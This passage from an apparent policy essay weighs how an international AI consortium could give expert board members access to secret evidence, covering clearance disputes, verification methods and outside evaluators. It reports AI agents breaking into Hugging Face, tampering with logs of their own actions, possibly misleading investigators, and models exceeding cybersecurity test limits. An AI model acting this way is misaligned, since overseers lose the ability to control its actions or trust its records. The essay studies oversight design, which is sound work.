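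Legislation could remove the first obstacle and might remove the second. *Egan* leaves room for Congress to provide otherwise. The act approving American membership could give board members access by virtue of their office and let a named court review any suspension in private. Hastings-Woodhouse already wants an act of Congress to give her board its legal authority, so the same law could cover access and review.

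A president might still claim that the Constitution gives him final authority over secrets, and no court has decided whether Congress can overrule him on clearances. Congress could also change its mind. In 1987 it passed a law to close the PLO's offices in the United States. In 1988 a federal judge in New York refused to apply the law to the PLO's mission to the UN, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to override the Headquarters Agreement. If Congress had said so, he would probably have had to order the mission closed.

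Congress's control of spending may be more dependable. Congress could forbid the use of federal money to deploy a model while the United States was ignoring an appeal panel ruling. A president would have more trouble arguing that the Constitution entitled him to spend the money anyway.

A host will probably also insist on a security exception. The American Additional Protocol has one, and the U.S. State Department notes that the department or agency concerned alone decides when to use it. If a charter copied that clause unchanged, one official could set aside all nine rules. The consortium might have to accept the exception, but it could attach consequences to its use, such as postponing the vote.

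### Data centres in several states

Placing data centres in several states lets other members retaliate against a host that bars their citizens. It also lets an expert barred from B repeat in C many of the tests that B's staff ran, if the consortium keeps the same model in both states. But she could not check what happened during training in B, because a test of the finished model doesn't show everything about how its developers made it.

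Forethought's plan to split the encrypted model weights among the nine founders would give them further leverage, if it proves technically feasible. Decrypting the weights would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four could refuse. They could do so to defend an expert whom the United States had excluded, without going to an American court. But once the weights had been decrypted and a working copy was running in the host's data centre, the other founders would have to rely on their kill switches.

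Each additional site gives thieves another target and gives another government a say over who may enter. A consortium might also build in a non-member country, perhaps because electricity is cheap there. In a similar case, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a member with a facility in a non-member country to take all necessary measures to get that country to accept inspectors. If the member fails, it must show that it took those measures.

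### A clearance suspended two weeks before a vote

Suppose the engineer from state A sits on the board with six other experts. State B is the main host, and state C has a smaller data centre. The board will vote on day 14 on whether to deploy a new model. Four experts can block deployment, and four, including the engineer, intend to do so. On day 0, B suspends her clearance, citing secret evidence.

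If the charter copied INFCIRC/153 and treated the suspension as a withdrawal of acceptance, events might go as follows:

- **Day 0:** B's objection takes effect at once. The head of the consortium has to withdraw her designation immediately, and B does not have to explain itself.
- **Day 3:** The head proposes a substitute. B now has 30 days to reply.
- **Day 14:** The board votes with six experts. Three object, one fewer than the charter requires, and the consortium deploys the model.
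- **Day 33:** B accepts the substitute or turns him down. Only if it keeps refusing people can the head refer the matter to the board.
- **Day 60 or later:** If the consortium asked for arbitration on day 0 and B did not cooperate, the tribunal might now have its third member. The model has been in use for more than six weeks.

B has broken no rule, and nobody outside its government knows whether the evidence exists.

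A combined set of rules could change this. The following version is only an illustration, and the time limits are invented:

- B can suspend her access to its own papers and sites at once, but the suspension lapses after three days unless a review panel of three extends it.
- Only the panel can take away her vote, and B must show it the evidence by day 2.
- Once the board has scheduled a vote, B can't use one of its two capped objections against a serving member.
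- The panel can postpone the vote by up to 14 days.
- She has a visa for C for her whole term, and can read papers and vote at the consortium's office there.
- If the panel rules against B and B still prevents her from voting, her seat stays empty and counts as an objection to deployment.
- If the panel removes her, a reserve member whom all the states have already accepted takes her place.

None of the AGI proposals described earlier contains all of these rules. The three-day limit adapts Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for emergency halts, under which any technical employee can stop a training run but a longer stop needs approval from someone more senior. The ban on late objections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the cap and the reserve list come from *Annex 1901.2*. The second site is part of Forethought's plan.

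| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | B suspends her clearance. The consortium cuts off her access to B's papers and data centre. She keeps her vote and her access in C. |
| 1 | She flies to C. The panel appoints a special advocate for her. |
| 2 | B shows the panel an intelligence report that she secretly met a foreign intelligence officer at a conference. The panel tells her the allegation but not the source. |
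| 3 | The panel extends the suspension, because such a meeting could be serious. |
| 4–8 | She gives the panel her travel records and the name of a witness. The vetting office checks both. Meanwhile she repeats some of the safety tests in C. |
| 9 | The advocate questions B's officials in private. |
| 10 | The panel rules. |
| 14 | The board votes, unless the panel has postponed the vote. |

If the panel finds the report unconvincing and B restores her access on day 10, she has four days to read B's papers. She and the other three objectors can then block the deployment on day 14.

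If the panel believes the report, she loses her seat and the reserve member replaces her. The panel postpones the vote to day 28 so he can study the evidence. If he supports the deployment, B gets the result it wanted, but only after convincing three outsiders that she was a risk. A forged report might convince them too, since they may have no way to check B's source.

B could also refuse to show the panel anything. The suspension then lapses on day 3, though B can still keep her out of its data centre. She votes from C, and has another reason to object because she has seen only part of the evidence. The four objections block the deployment. B would do better to let her in and try to persuade her.

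These rules have a drawback if B was right about her, because she could read the papers in C for ten more days after losing access to B's secrets on day 0. C could protect itself by suspending her access for three days on B's word, and the panel could extend that suspension too. Any longer protection would depend on the evidence B was willing to share.

The second-sponsor rule would help her less at this speed. If B persuaded A to withdraw her clearance on day 5, another state would have to rely on the vetting office's existing file, because a new investigation could take months. The panel would have to decide whether that file was sufficient for her to keep working in C until the vote.

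B might instead want to delay the model's deployment. It could suspend a member who supported deployment, hoping that she would vote no without the evidence or that the panel would postpone the vote. The panel could postpone it for no more than 14 days, and the member could still vote yes if the tests in C satisfied her. B would have less reason to try this if the panel published its finding that the suspension was unjustified.

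After losing the vote, B could still deploy the model on its own. Under Forethought's plan, B would need five other founders to help decrypt the weights, unless a decrypted copy was already running in its data centre for testing. If one was, the charter's rules on clearances and voting could not stop B, and the other members would have to decide whether to use their kill switches.

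## Checking a secret project without full access to its secrets

Many disputes over clearances and site passes would not arise if expert members needed to see fewer secrets. Weapons inspectors have methods for checking a single fact at a secret site while its owner keeps everything else covered, and some of these methods would work for AI. But somebody has to decide what stays covered, and that decision gives the host another way to influence the expert.

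### What a board member needs to know

Before voting on whether to deploy a model, a member needs the results of its safety tests, including the ones it failed. She also needs the incident records, which show what the model has done outside the tests, and the security findings, because thieves can steal even a safe model from a badly guarded data centre. Finally, she needs to know what the tests could have missed, for instance because the testers had only a few days.

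Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the board would receive much of this routinely. The technical teams would report at regular intervals, and also each time the project increased its effective computing power by a set amount or a model showed a capability on an agreed list. They would have to report a capability well before it became dangerous enough to justify a halt.

An expert board member doesn't need access to the model's weights. She would learn nothing from reading billions of numbers, and only needs someone to run the tests she asks for. She also doesn't need most of the training code or the names of intelligence sources. She may need to know that a foreign service is trying to steal the model, but not who reported it.

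Some secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. The training code includes the rules for rewarding the model, and those rules may explain why it misbehaves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. A list of unrepaired security weaknesses would also help a thief. The project could tell her how serious each weakness is and whether staff have fixed it, without explaining how to exploit it.

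In a government project, officials would probably classify some of this evidence, so she would still need a clearance. But a lower level might be enough, and denying her the highest level would then give the government less influence over her vote.

### Managed access and information barriers

Managed access lets an inspector check a specific fact without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for it in challenge inspections, which one member can request at a site in another member's territory if it suspects a violation. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive there. It can propose a different boundary for the inspection, but it must let them inside the final boundary within 108 hours of their arrival. In the meantime, it must record the vehicles leaving the site.

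The host then negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see. It can put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention, or ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way.

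No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so nobody has tested these rules against a host with something to hide.

Under INFCIRC/153, a government that considers some of a plant's design information especially sensitive can ask the IAEA to examine it on the government's premises. The IAEA doesn't have to receive a copy, as long as it can easily examine the information there again. This reduces the risk of leaks, but inspectors have to enter the country to read the information, so visas matter even more.

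Information barriers go further, because the inspector never sees the secret at all. Scientists designed them to confirm that a container holds a real nuclear warhead, or a part of one, without revealing its design. A typical system works as follows:

1. The host places the item in a closed container.
2. Detectors measure the neutrons and gamma rays coming from it.
3. A computer in a shielded box compares the measurements with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium.
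4. The box shows a green or red light for each question and keeps no record of the measurements.

The inspector has to trust the information barrier's results, and the host has to trust that the box doesn't reveal secrets. The host won't let the inspector take the box apart once it has measured a real warhead. One answer is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take home and examine. American scientists demonstrated an information barrier on a real weapon component to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, but no arms control treaty has used one.

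In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without recording its secrets. The host sets each detector to a secret starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same total. The inspector sees only whether the totals match. He randomly chooses which detectors to use on which item, so the host can't adjust them to suit a fake. Researchers tested the idea in 2016 on blocks of steel and aluminium.

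These methods work because physicists know what to look for in a warhead. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI model is safe, so a green light could confirm only something narrower, such as that the deployed model is the one the board's experts tested.

### The same methods applied to AI

In supervised testing, the expert brings her own tests, the project's staff run the model, and she sees its answers but not its weights. Outside evaluators already test commercial models this way, though often on short schedules. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists eight days for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio to test GPT-5.5 and two weeks for METR to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

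The developer may also change the model after the tests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI then claimed to have fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

Testing also creates security risks. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. This is a reason to hold the most dangerous tests at the project's own site, where the expert again needs a visa and a pass.

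Secure reading rooms are the easiest method to copy. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors who were suing it inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. A consortium could do the same with incident records and safety cases. A reader could still memorise a page and repeat it later, so this method also needs a secrecy agreement.

Computation can also prove a result without revealing its inputs. In one method, the developer loads an encrypted model into a sealed area of a processor, and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The chip runs the tests on the model and signs the result, and neither side sees the other's material. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. But later that year other researchers showed that someone with physical access to such machines could extract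 their signing keys with less than $1,000 of equipment. A host state would have that access and could use the keys to forge results.

The other method, a zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer commits to a fixed model by publishing a digital fingerprint of it, and can then prove, without revealing the weights, that this model gave a particular answer. In 2025 researchers produced such a proof for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under half a minute. Today's leading models are far larger, and proving the results of a full set of safety tests on one is not yet practical. The proof also can't show whether the tests were well designed.

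### How outsiders get into AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigation that followed provides the most detailed account of outside access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms the investigators worked under. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

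OpenAI at first gave the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. It set the dates they could investigate. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request, but none covered the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could publish the broad terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

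In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

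Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, instead says that Anthropic may remove this information from METR's publications. The difference matters because a reviewer who can read a secret but not publish it can still judge whether it affects the conclusion.

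OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

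Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

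OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", so each company can choose its own auditor.

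A company can choose an auditor that has other reasons to please it. Anthropic is paying Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model and choose the experts who do it, including members of a scientific panel that it selects. The experts must be independent of AI developers, and the Act gives a developer no right to reject a particular expert. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a secret government project might fall outside it.

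| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | Who can exclude a person |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI agreed to the investigation with METR and Redwood | Not specified, but OpenAI controlled entry |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Transluce | OpenAI, which approves each person |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | Not reported |
| White House accord | Each company | Not reported |
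| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission |

None of these arrangements is known to require a government clearance, but the secrets involved belong to companies, which can show them to anyone they trust. A consortium might not have that freedom, because its host government could classify the same material and require a clearance to read it. A government can already override a company's terms, as the United States did when it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

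### Control through the selection of evidence

A host that can't refuse an expert can still choose what she reads, and that choice can mislead her even when nobody intends it to. For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage of a project. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and they learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name, usually that of one of the main organisers.

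The expert could choose records at random instead. Suppose a project has 1,000 incident reports, ten of which reveal a serious fault. If she reads 50 chosen at random, she has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If she reads 200, the chance is about 89%. If the host picked the reports, it could leave out all ten.

Random selection works only if the list is complete. If the host leaves the ten reports off it, she will never find them, however many she draws. Wijk and colleagues tested for gaps by taking a random sample of 100 messages the agents had sent to one another and looking in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, but it would have had to alter them consistently to hide something.

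Direct logs would make that harder. The data centre could automatically send the board a digital fingerprint of each day's records, so the board could detect any later change. The fingerprint would not help if the record was false from the start. Some of the agents at OpenAI tampered with the records of their own actions, so the logs need to come from a system that the model can't reach.

An expert with complete logs may still be unable to read them all. The transcripts at OpenAI were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to find the important passages. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A board should be able to search the logs with a model from another developer, or at least have people check a random sample of the passages the AI did not select.

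Experts also need a right to report that their access was insufficient. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the limits of Apollo's work. Unlike an evaluator, who can only hope that readers take notice, a board member can also vote no.

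A board member might still hesitate to complain if she depended on the host for future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they drafted and redacted parts of their report with a concern not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. A member with a fixed term and a guaranteed right of access would be under less pressure.

The right to report is also of little use if she doesn't know what is missing. Employees can often tell her, so it matters who controls interviews. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals may now say less. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. A charter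 could guarantee these interviews to every board member and protect the employees who take part.
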